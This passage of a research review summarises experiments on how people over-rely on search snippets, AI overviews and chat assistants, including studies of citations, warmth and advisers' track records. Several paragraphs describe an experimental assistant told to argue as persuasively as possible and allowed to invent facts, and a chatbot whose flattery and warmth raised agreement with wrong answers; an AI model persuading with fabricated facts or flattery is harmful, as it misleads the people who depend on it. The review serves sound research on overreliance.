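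People seem to have followed the snippet about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The wrong snippet changed the answers of 33 of the 60 people who began with the right answer (55%), and the right snippet changed the answers of 24 of the 38 who began with the wrong one (63%). Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points after a wrong snippet and rose by only 15 after a right one, but more people started out right, so a wrong snippet could mislead more people than a right one could correct.

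The repeated rows also affect some of the paper's other tests. Bink and colleagues reported that people who were unsure of their first answer ended up wrong more often overall than confident people (46.4% compared with 40.3%). When each answer is counted once, that difference is well within chance. The unsure participants also switched answers more often (50.5% of the time compared with 26.4%), and this difference is large enough to remain significant when each answer is counted once. After seeing a wrong snippet, 80.4% of the unsure participants gave the wrong answer, compared with 43.8% of the confident ones.

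### When people can search for themselves

The participants couldn't open any of the results, and the results supported each answer equally, so the snippet was the obvious way to choose between them. Someone who assumed that search engines usually choose good snippets might reasonably have accepted its answer. On a real page, most of the results below a wrong snippet might contradict it.

A later experiment in *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. Its 261 participants typed their own searches and could open the results, which came from a real search service. Each was assigned one of the same questions, excluding the one about sealants. One group saw ten links, and another also saw an AI-written overview. The researchers had instructed the model to give the wrong answer whenever someone tried to get a direct answer to the medical question. This was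 meant to reveal overreliance, because anyone who depended on the overview alone would probably answer wrongly.

A third group had the same overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources without answering the question. For example, it encouraged them to look at what other websites said about a claim. The coaching did not significantly improve their answers or make them explore the results more. The researchers think this was largely because chatting took time away from exploring, and because people tended to favour positive information.

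### Where people look

A snippet can outweigh the other results partly because people spend more time reading it. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of 30 people as they researched 20 questions from real Bing searches. Six people saw only ordinary results, 12 saw one direct answer above those results, and 12 saw several answers.

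In the group with one answer, half the answers were useful and half were on the right subject but didn't answer the question. For the question of how Medicare differs from Medicaid, two American health programmes, the unhelpful passage was about phone calls asking for financial information. Such a passage is easier to dismiss than a wrong answer, so this experiment tests how people deal with unhelpful answers, not false ones.

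A useful direct answer took up 50.2% of the time people spent looking at items on the results page. Without a direct answer, the first ordinary result took up 30.7%. People finished in an average of 86 seconds with a useful answer, 89 with a useless one and 104 with none. Only the difference between a useful answer and none was significant.

People left without opening a page in 14% of searches with a useful answer, 5% of those with a useless one and 2% of those with none. Wu and colleagues suggest that the 5% may be a sign that people trust the answer box too much. But each percentage is based on 120 searches, so the difference between 5% and 2% is six searches versus two.

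The tests also have a milder version of the counting problem, because they treat 600 searches by 30 people as if they were independent. The figures for ordinary results all come from the same six people, so one or two slow readers could have raised the 104-second average considerably.

Attention alone can't explain the effect of a wrong snippet. In the 2022 medical experiment, people had to rate every result, so they gave the other nine at least some attention, but most still ended up with the snippet's answer. They spent about the same time on each kind of page, between 93 and 98 seconds on average.

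### School uniforms and Australian elections

Unlike the medical questions, many searches are about matters of opinion, so a snippet can change people's minds without making them wrong. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, studied 182 people who had no strong view on a debated topic: whether students should have to wear school uniforms, whether obesity is a disease, or whether intellectual property rights should exist.

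Each results page on a topic had the same four articles in the first four places, two on each side of the question. The researchers varied which article came first and appeared in a snippet box. People could open the results, but only 17.6% did, and about half of their clicks were on the snippet.

Attitudes moved towards the snippet's position. On a scale from −3 to 3, people whose snippet supported the claim moved up by an average of 0.55 points, and those whose snippet opposed it moved down by 0.28. The 0.83-point difference is 0.70 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. However, the researchers had excluded everyone with a firm opinion, who would probably have moved less.

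Some participants also adopted the snippet's type of argument, such as one about fairness or about money. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven types. Of the 99 people who hadn't used their snippet's type before seeing it, 32 did afterwards, more than the one in seven the researchers expected by chance. But some types are much more common than others. People writing about school uniforms, for example, are more likely to mention fairness than ecology, whatever snippet they saw. Comparing people who saw different snippets on the same topic would have been a better test.

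The people who followed the snippet don't seem to have been especially careless. Those who searched longer changed their views about as much as those who searched quickly, and many gave thoughtful reasons. One wrote that the snippet "did not seem like it came from a reputable source".

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined whether a single answer could change votes. They asked Americans to choose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia, and most knew almost nothing about either. In one experiment, 177 people saw search results that favoured each candidate in turn, and 119 of them also saw an answer box supporting one candidate.

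The box increased votes for its candidate by 38.6%. This is a relative increase, so if 50 people in 100 supported the candidate beforehand, about 69 would afterwards, a net gain of about 19.

In another experiment, with 421 people, the search results themselves favoured one candidate. Votes for that candidate rose by 44.1% without a box and 48.7% with a box favouring the same candidate, a difference that was not significant. A box may matter most when the other results are evenly balanced, as they were in the 2022 medical experiment.

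The boxes were openly partisan. One began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", which is much blunter than most snippets. When the results were balanced, the box changed votes but not people's ratings of how likeable or trustworthy the candidates were. Participants had no stake in the election, so some may have followed the box's recommendation for lack of a preference. Votes for the candidate the box favoured rose by 12.5% among people who said they noticed the bias and by 44.4% among those who didn't.

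Epstein and colleagues also tested an imitation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. One spoken answer, with no search results, increased votes for the favoured candidate by 43.8%, only slightly more than the 38.6% for an answer box above balanced results. This suggests that a list of links may offer little protection against a biased answer, but the comparison is loose because the election and the wording were different.

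The researchers calculate that biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in an American election, and they argue that the true effect might be larger because voters could see similar answers for months. Their experiment can't support an estimate that precise, because they deliberately chose unfamiliar candidates, while American voters already know a good deal about their candidates and hear about them from many other sources.

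### Knowledge panels

Ludolph, Allam and Schulz (2016), in *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing*, tested whether a better panel could help people who were reading about vaccination. They gave 279 people ten minutes to search an imitation of Google where half the websites supported vaccination and half opposed it. Some saw a panel with a plain definition from the World Health Organization, some saw a technical one from Wikipedia, and the rest saw no definition. About half the participants also saw a warning about false or misleading information online.

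People with the plain definition scored 1.18 points higher on a nine-question knowledge test than people with the technical one. They were also less worried about side effects, though this difference was only just significant. The warning had no significant effect on either measure.

Ludolph and colleagues did not find that people with the plain definition did significantly better than people with no definition, so the experiment shows only that a plain panel is better than a technical one. The panels' sources could also explain part of that difference, because the technical panel linked to a Wikipedia article that discussed side effects and the controversy over vaccines.

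Participants rated the two panels about equally useful, although one left them knowing less than the other did. Asking people only whether they found the panel helpful would not have revealed this difference in knowledge.

Other studies have examined how people use panels to judge news websites. For *Investigating the Effects of Google's Search Engine Result Page*, Lurie and Mustafaraj (2018) interviewed 30 students as they looked up three unfamiliar news sites on Google. The researchers didn't vary the panels at random, so the interviews show what students thought had influenced them, which may not be what actually did.

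About half of the students named the panel's "Awards" tab as the most persuasive element. It listed Pulitzer Prize nominations for The Tennessean, a Nashville newspaper. Even so, seven of the 30 students judged the newspaper not credible, four of them because they distrusted local journalism. A panel can supply a relevant fact without readers understanding its importance.

Students were also unsure who had written the panels. Some thought the news sites wrote their own, and others credited Wikipedia. This matters because praise from an independent source is better evidence than a newspaper's description of itself.

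The results page for the third site, The Christian Times, confused two things with similar names. Google's panel named the wrong parent company, and several search results were about a defunct fake news site called Christian Times Newspaper. All 30 students judged the real site not credible. The search results probably hurt the site's credibility more than the panel did. The mix-up wasn't the only reason, because nine students also counted the word "Christian" against the site.

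Rothschild, Lurie and Mustafaraj (2019) reported this study and a second one in *How the Interplay of Google and Wikipedia Affects Perceptions*, and concluded that people consider panel features important when judging a news site.

### A one-sided summary of a two-sided page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, which tested AI summaries, and reported it in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who audited AI Overviews.) The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and recruited 2,004 American adults in April 2025. Each person read an imitation results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

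Every page had 12 results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, which emphasised either the benefits or the harms and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries using only the headlines and descriptions on the page, so they contained no new information. A summary of raw milk's benefits, for example, covered digestion, allergies, immunity and nutrition but none of the risks. The full page presented both sides.

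Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a summary of benefits had attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and those who saw a summary of harms had attitudes 0.40 points less favourable. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, but even small effects can matter when billions of people use a search feature.

The summaries also affected what people intended to consume and which policies they supported. When the two kinds of summary were considered separately, only the summaries of harms had a significant effect on these measures. But the difference between the two kinds was not significant, so it is too early to conclude that warnings are more persuasive than praise.

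Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic. People with more trust in AI were also more easily persuaded on several measures. But the researchers asked about familiarity and trust after people had read the page, so the page could have affected those answers too.

These changes in attitude differ from factual errors. Participants rated, for instance, how good or bad, harmful or beneficial, and foolish or wise it was to drink raw milk. Someone can move half a point on such a scale without believing anything false, and every sentence in a one-sided summary can be true. Becoming slightly warmer towards school uniforms therefore doesn't show overreliance in the way that adopting a wrong answer about traction does. Of these experiments, the 2022 one with medical questions provides the clearest evidence of overreliance.

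A slanted summary can still do harm. A reader who takes in less about the risk of infection and comes away with a better opinion of raw milk may decide to drink it. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to measure what people know about the risks as well as how they feel about the product.

The experiment also left out much of what people do in a real search. Participants couldn't open the results, and the web addresses were invented, so nobody could favour a site they already trusted. The researchers measured attitudes only once, a few minutes after participants read the page, so the effects may not last.

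### Position, box and wording

A direct answer usually comes first, has a distinctive box and addresses the question in plain words. Any of these could make it persuasive.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving the same summary. Attitudes shifted further when the summary was at the top, by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms. The two results were significant together, but the benefits result was not significant alone.

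The overall effects are averages across the two positions, so the effect at each position can be roughly estimated. A summary of harms lowered attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. A summary of benefits raised them by about 0.45 and 0.30. Moving a summary to the middle therefore removed between a third and a half of its effect. The rest must have come from something other than position, such as the AI label or the way the summary condensed one side of the argument.

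People were more influenced by a summary at the top of the page, but its position had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted it to be accurate.

Some evidence on wording comes from the vaccination experiment, which kept the panel in the same place and changed only its contents. People learned more from the plain version, though its source also differed. The eye-tracking study also suggests that the text matters. People spent about 38% of their viewing time on the results page looking at useless answers, compared with 50% for useful ones in the same position and kind of box.

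The effect of the box itself is the hardest to isolate. People spent 31% of their viewing time on an ordinary first result and 38% on a useless answer in a box, which suggests that the box alone adds little. But these figures come from different small groups of people, and a helpful ordinary result may interest people more than a useless boxed one.

In the experiment on debated topics, the article in the box was always the first result, so position and box changed together. In the 2022 medical experiment, adding a snippet also added a passage that the researchers had chosen because it answered the question directly. None of these experiments ran the cleaner test of showing all participants the same passage first and putting a box around it for only half of them.

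## Experiments with chat assistants, search and fixed advice

Nearly all of those experiments used an imitation results page. To learn whether chat assistants have similar effects, researchers need to set two groups the same task, giving one an AI tool and the other a search engine.

### The same task with an AI tool or a search engine

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a shopping task in spring 2023. They asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. They randomly gave each person either a search engine that returned links or a tool, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, that returned a written answer with no sources.

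On the first four choices, the AI tool was usually right, and both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The AI group took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for the search group. The fifth choice deliberately included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the model often gave that car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that choice, 93% of the search group chose correctly, but only 47% of the AI group did.

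Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it and 24 got a right one, depending largely on how they had phrased the question. All 27 chose the wrong car and all 24 chose the right one, so, like User B, they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again. The AI group and the other group rated their results as equally reliable, and the AI group enjoyed the task much more.

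The participants had little reason to be careful, because they earned $4 whatever they chose. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, though that affects how often errors occur more than how people respond to them. A bigger limitation is that the tool treated every question as new and so couldn't hold a conversation, which made it more like an AI Overview with no results below it than like ChatGPT.

Other comparisons have found little difference in average performance. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes one by Kaiser and colleagues in which ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users but did no worse. It also describes one by Liang and colleagues in which people felt more successful with Bing Chat than with ordinary Bing searches, although they performed about equally well with both. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*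 (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which people learned roughly as much about politics from chatbots as from Google. But when an assistant is mostly right, average performance is a poor measure of how people do when it is wrong.

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, 22 participants answered the four medical questions from the 2022 snippet experiment. They had web results on one side of the screen and a GPT-3.5 chatbot on the other, and could choose which to use. The chatbot gave no sources by default.

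| Does the treatment work? | Right answers before | Right answers after | Confidence before (out of 7) | Confidence after (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealants (yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
| Melatonin (yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |
| Antioxidants (no) | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Traction (no) | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |

By the end, people were slightly more confident about traction, which 14% got right, than about melatonin, which 95% got right. Most had come to believe that all four treatments work. That fits the earlier finding that search engines and AI systems both do worse when the correct answer is "no".

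Most people used both search and the chatbot for the traction question, and only one relied on the chatbot alone, so the chatbot wasn't solely to blame for the wrong answers. Across all the questions, people were right 77% of the time with search alone, 76% with chat alone and 47% with both, but they tended to use both for the two questions that most people got wrong.

The difference in checking was clearer. People used only the chatbot on 17 occasions and tried to verify the answer on just one of them. They had also felt surer beforehand than those who used both tools, which may partly explain why they checked so little. One participant remarked that the chatbot gave no source and then said, "I would actually trust 100% what the right-side ChatAI says."

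### Advisers with good and bad records

People normally use the same assistant many times, so they might learn how far to rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. One was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard enough that students averaged about 49%, no better than guessing. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong.

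The adviser argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. To give it a track record, the researchers made it always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time on the first four questions. Some participants saw the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

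The third experiment had 420 undergraduates at an American university. For each student's fifth question, the researchers picked the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant therefore always argued for a wrong answer on that question, even if it had been right on the first four. Half the groups had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer.

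| | Gave up a correct answer when the assistant had been right four times | Gave up a correct answer when it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who were told the correct answers followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one that was always wrong. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. Students followed the always-wrong assistant slightly more (48% versus 38%), but that difference could easily be chance.

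Every student in the 67% abandoned a right answer, so the figure does not measure well-placed reliance. Feedback had given these students good reason to rely on the assistant, and they were then more likely to accept its first error than students who had received no feedback (38%). A good record is useful evidence that an assistant is reliable, but it doesn't show which of its answers are wrong.

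### Learning from feedback

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. About half the time, the assistant argued for the truth. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance.

Among 123 students who received feedback, 95% switched to the assistant's answer when it had always been right, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had always been wrong. Among 128 students without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

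The 61% is hard to justify, because when a question has two possible answers and an adviser is always wrong, its disagreement is a reason to keep one's own answer. Students may have doubted that four errors meant a fifth, but they clearly didn't think well of the assistant. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. Their reliance on it stayed high after their trust had fallen.

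Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time, before it had any track record. But a rate that high has little room to rise, and in the third experiment, where people switched less often, feedback about a good record did seem to increase reliance. The evidence that trust starts high is therefore stronger than the evidence that people lose it rather than gain it.

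The fourth experiment also compared AI with human advisers. The 263 adults who received advice were recruited online and advised by either GPT-5 or another participant, and all got feedback. Across all the questions, their final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65%, including questions on which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with their initial answer, and 90% of those whose AI adviser had a perfect record switched to its answer, compared with 51% of those whose human adviser had the same record.

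This doesn't mean that people would follow an AI over a doctor, because the human advisers were not experts. They also argued against their own initial answer about half the time, and their messages were typically a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when assigned the correct answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A record of being right may not make advisers much more persuasive if they can't explain their answers.

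Feedback is rarely as quick or clear outside a laboratory. A traveller who follows bad advice about when to take melatonin and sleeps badly may blame the flight instead of the advice. Real assistants are also right on some questions and wrong on others, which makes their reliability harder to judge.

Even experts with immediate feedback are slow to act on it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players whose AI teammates could answer on their own and lose points for the team. Players could silence an AI teammate for the rest of a game, and eight of the nine teams scored more by doing so. But 73% of these decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had already lost points. Gor and colleagues calculated the ideal moment using perfect knowledge of what the AI would do next, so some delay was unavoidable.

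### A one-line hint and a snippet

Among laboratory comparisons with a conversation, the hint in the third experiment is the closest equivalent to a search snippet. It was a single message, under a label naming the AI assistant, that presented one answer as correct, and students could not reply to it. The researchers chose the questions and assigned the answers in the same way for both formats, and placed students in the groups at random. Overall, 42% gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint.

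The gap between a real snippet and a real chat could well be smaller than that. Unlike a snippet, the hint gave no reason or source, and a passage from a well-known hospital might persuade many more people. The conversational assistant also had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to invent facts. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake has no such instructions and may back down when challenged, whereas the AI in these experiments conceded in only 4% of conversations.

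The students and their situation were also unusual. They earned nothing for correct answers, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. In the 2022 experiment, a wrong snippet misled a larger share of the people who had started out right. The two results aren't comparable, though, because most of those people had been unsure of their answers, while these students were nearly certain of theirs.

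Students were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones in conversation, which a count of switches doesn't show. On the first four questions, students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. People may be able to spot a flaw in an argument, but a bare answer gives them nothing to evaluate.

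That advantage depends on already having a firm opinion. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was true. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People often ask an assistant because they don't know the answer, so many are probably closer to the second group.

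### Who checks, and when

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Checking was easy because a button beside each answer opened Google's results for the question. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. This comparison wasn't possible in the click studies of AI Overviews.

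People who trusted chatbots more checked websites less, and people who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot checked more. Many people left the study when they learned that they had to install the extension, so those who installed it may have been unusual.

Opening more websites wasn't associated with better accuracy. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which web pages conflict or mislead. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but several sources credit elephants, which passed the test in 2006. In terms of the checking rule, visiting one website had a low chance of exposing the error. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate, but they may have differed in other ways.

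Møller and colleagues asked 917 people in the United States and Britain questions that could be answered from news videos, including reports on the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant built on Google's Gemini. For one group, the assistant gave correct answers in the first two rounds and false ones in the third.

In that third round, people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a video were right only about 20% of the time, but average confidence was still around 4.5 out of 5, much the same as in the other groups. People who had watched it were only 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than people with no assistant. Participants chose whether to watch, so part of the difference between those who watched and those who didn't may be that careful people watched more.

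More people checked the video when the assistant gave false answers, but most still didn't. For short videos, 15.7% of the group that received false answers asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part, compared with 7.9% of the group whose assistant was always accurate. For longer videos, the shares were 13.8% and 9.9%.

Over the three rounds, more people asked the assistant without watching the video. They had some reason to, since an accurate assistant saved time and raised the accuracy of people who skipped the video by 27 to 35 percentage points. Relying on it worked well until its answers became false, and most people could not notice the change without watching.

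### Four differences between search and chat

A chat assistant usually shows no rival results, takes follow-up questions, writes fluently and in a friendly tone, and can adapt its answer to the user. Any of these features might affect how much people rely on it, but most experiments change several at once.

No study here tested the absence of rival results on its own. Spatharioti and colleagues came closest. Their participants relied more on a wrong answer when they had no links, but the researchers had replaced the links with a written answer, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The imitation of Alexa, which showed no results, changed votes only slightly more than an answer box above balanced results did. These findings suggest that people rely more on an answer when the alternatives are missing, but how much more is unknown.

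No experiment has tested **follow-up questions** separately either. The students who received hints couldn't ask any, but they also received no explanation. Among the conversations, longer ones were no more persuasive, and in one experiment they were slightly less so. Yazan and colleagues found that people were somewhat more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than usual. These are only correlations, but they give no sign that follow-up questions increase overreliance, and they may reduce it.

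Yazan and colleagues isolated warmth, one part of tone, by having a chatbot rewrite the neutral answers with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to say more. The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.03). Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on checking.

The effect was significant only for wrong answers, which the researchers emphasise, but it was almost as large for right answers (p = 0.057), so warmth may have made people more agreeable in general. About 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message, so they were reacting to the tone of a fixed text. A search engine could write its summaries in the same style.

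Flattery, another part of tone, may also matter. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to win the argument. But the researchers didn't vary flattery at random, and GPT-5 was very persuasive although it flattered people much less than the earlier model did. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding by Anderl and colleagues that a conversational format made information seem more credible than static text, such as a Wikipedia article, and made inaccuracies harder to detect. This also suggests that people would rely more on conversational answers.

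None of these studies varied whether the adviser adapted to the user. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI could answer a person's objections and refer to earlier conversations. But the human advisers could adapt too, and people followed their advice much less, so the ability to adapt isn't enough to make an adviser persuasive.

The billiard-ball question also has the same answer for everyone. These experiments didn't test answers that depend on details the user provides, such as a traveller's flight. Those answers may also be harder to check, because a web page about melatonin won't mention that traveller's flight.

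## Experiments with source links and signals of uncertainty

A search engine or assistant that gives only one answer can still name its sources and show how certain the answer is. Either feature improves users' calibration only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, rather than raising or lowering both rates equally.

### The same text, presented six ways

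In spring 2024, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how an answer's presentation affects trust in it. They showed Google's AI-written responses to nine searches to 4,927 people, a sample designed to represent American adults. Five searches were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The others included how often adults need vaccines and how governments fight inflation.

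The researchers randomly assigned people to see the same text presented in different ways. One group saw the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw it laid out as a featured snippet, with a statement that AI had not written it. The other groups saw the AI version with source links, coloured highlighting, the percentage of users who had supposedly found it helpful, or a preceding explanation of how Google's AI search works.

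Participants rated each response for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of these ratings was its trust score. They also rated how willing they would be to share the response with a friend. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Version, compared with plain AI text | Change in trust | p-value | Change in willingness to share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet layout, "not AI" | +0.043 | 0.27 | +0.141 | 0.02 |
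| Source links | +0.091 | 0.03 | +0.121 | 0.04 |
| Highlighting | −0.157 | below 0.01 | −0.179 | below 0.01 |
| Percentage who found it helpful | +0.018 | 0.64 | +0.022 | 0.68 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.011 | 0.77 | +0.011 | 0.85 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but their evidence for this is weak. Their main analysis treats 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. The 2022 snippet experiment had a more serious form of this problem. As a check, Li and Aral shuffled people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as the ones they found. The p-values in the table come from that check, and the effect of the AI label on trust is not statistically significant in it. The effect on sharing remains significant, though the familiar snippet layout may account for some of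 it.

Links raised trust by about a tenth of a point. In some responses, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no measurable difference. But people who saw links made only 0.33 more clicks per page than people who didn't. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, people opened about one link for every three responses, so most had little chance to discover a bad one. The result is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind bad links.

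The response about inflation is more worrying because it was already partly wrong when Google produced it. It included tax cuts and higher government spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links still significantly increased trust in it.

Li and Aral also report that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. Green highlighting meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. However, participants saw either orange alone or both colors, so nobody saw high-confidence highlighting by itself.

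Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the average drop of 0.157 implies a drop of about 0.33 with orange alone and almost no change with both colours. The researchers had put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so becoming more doubtful may have been a sensible response.

The experiment measured what people said about trusting and sharing the responses, not whether they adopted wrong answers, and many of the policy questions have no settled answer. It therefore can't show whether links or highlighting made people's trust better match the responses' accuracy.

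### Irrelevant links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested both relevant citations and ones unrelated to the answer. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each reply. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links to relevant pages, while others saw links chosen at random from those for other participants' questions.

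People trusted replies with citations more than replies without them. The researchers report that even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations were no more persuasive than one.

Participants could reveal a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 9.8% of the replies that had citations. They had less trust in the replies whose links they checked. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or seeing the address may have made them suspicious.

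### Explanations and sources for right and wrong answers

Researchers have to record results for right and wrong answers separately to find out whether links help people tell them apart. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. The participants thought aloud and could ask follow-up questions, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

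ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and the participants ended up agreeing with 33 of those responses. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with nine of those responses. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

In a second round, the researchers suggested prompts such as asking for sources. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted its answer found the error by checking a source. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. But the suggested prompts changed few answers overall, and some people still accepted the error after checking a source.

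Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's responses came with or without an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail) and with or without three links. The last column below shows people's accuracy averaged over Theta's right and wrong responses.

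| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a remedy should. Chat assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison for them. Adding sources to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six percentage points and didn't reduce agreement with right ones.

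Even so, the participants did little better than chance. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is why the bare wrong answers were more convincing than the right ones. On easier questions, people might have rejected more of Theta's errors.

Sources also made people more confident in their own answers, and the increase was larger when Theta was right. Without sources or an explanation, people were more confident when Theta was wrong (an average of 4.92 out of 7) than when it was right (4.55). With sources alone, they were almost as confident when it was wrong (5.43) as when it was right (5.50).

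Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't.

These figures give a rough value for d, the chance that a check exposes an error. If the two groups were otherwise alike, opening a source kept about 17% of the people who would have accepted the wrong answer from doing so. In the pharmacy example, d was 80%. At 17%, checking the opening hours of even the distant pharmacy would take more time than it saved. But people chose whether to click, so the true benefit may be larger or smaller.

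Theta's links were also better than many in real search engines and assistants. Kim and colleagues found that they all led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate, so a wrong answer often came with pages that contradicted it. Real systems often cite pages that don't contain the claim, so reading them may not settle the question.

### When a response contradicts itself

Some of Theta's wrong answers also included details that showed they were wrong. One response contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half.

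Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the others in ways that made their answers easier to reject.

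The result is encouraging because readers can find a warning sign like a contradiction without opening another page. But about seven in ten people still accepted the answer, even though the responses were under 180 words and the researchers expected most people to be able to spot the conflict. An interface that pointed out the two incompatible figures might help more.

### Rejecting right answers too

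An intervention that makes people more cautious will probably prevent some overreliance, but it may also lead them to reject good advice. A fall in overreliance therefore does not by itself show that people have become better at judging advice.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared several interventions in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose the advice so that people saw both good and bad examples.

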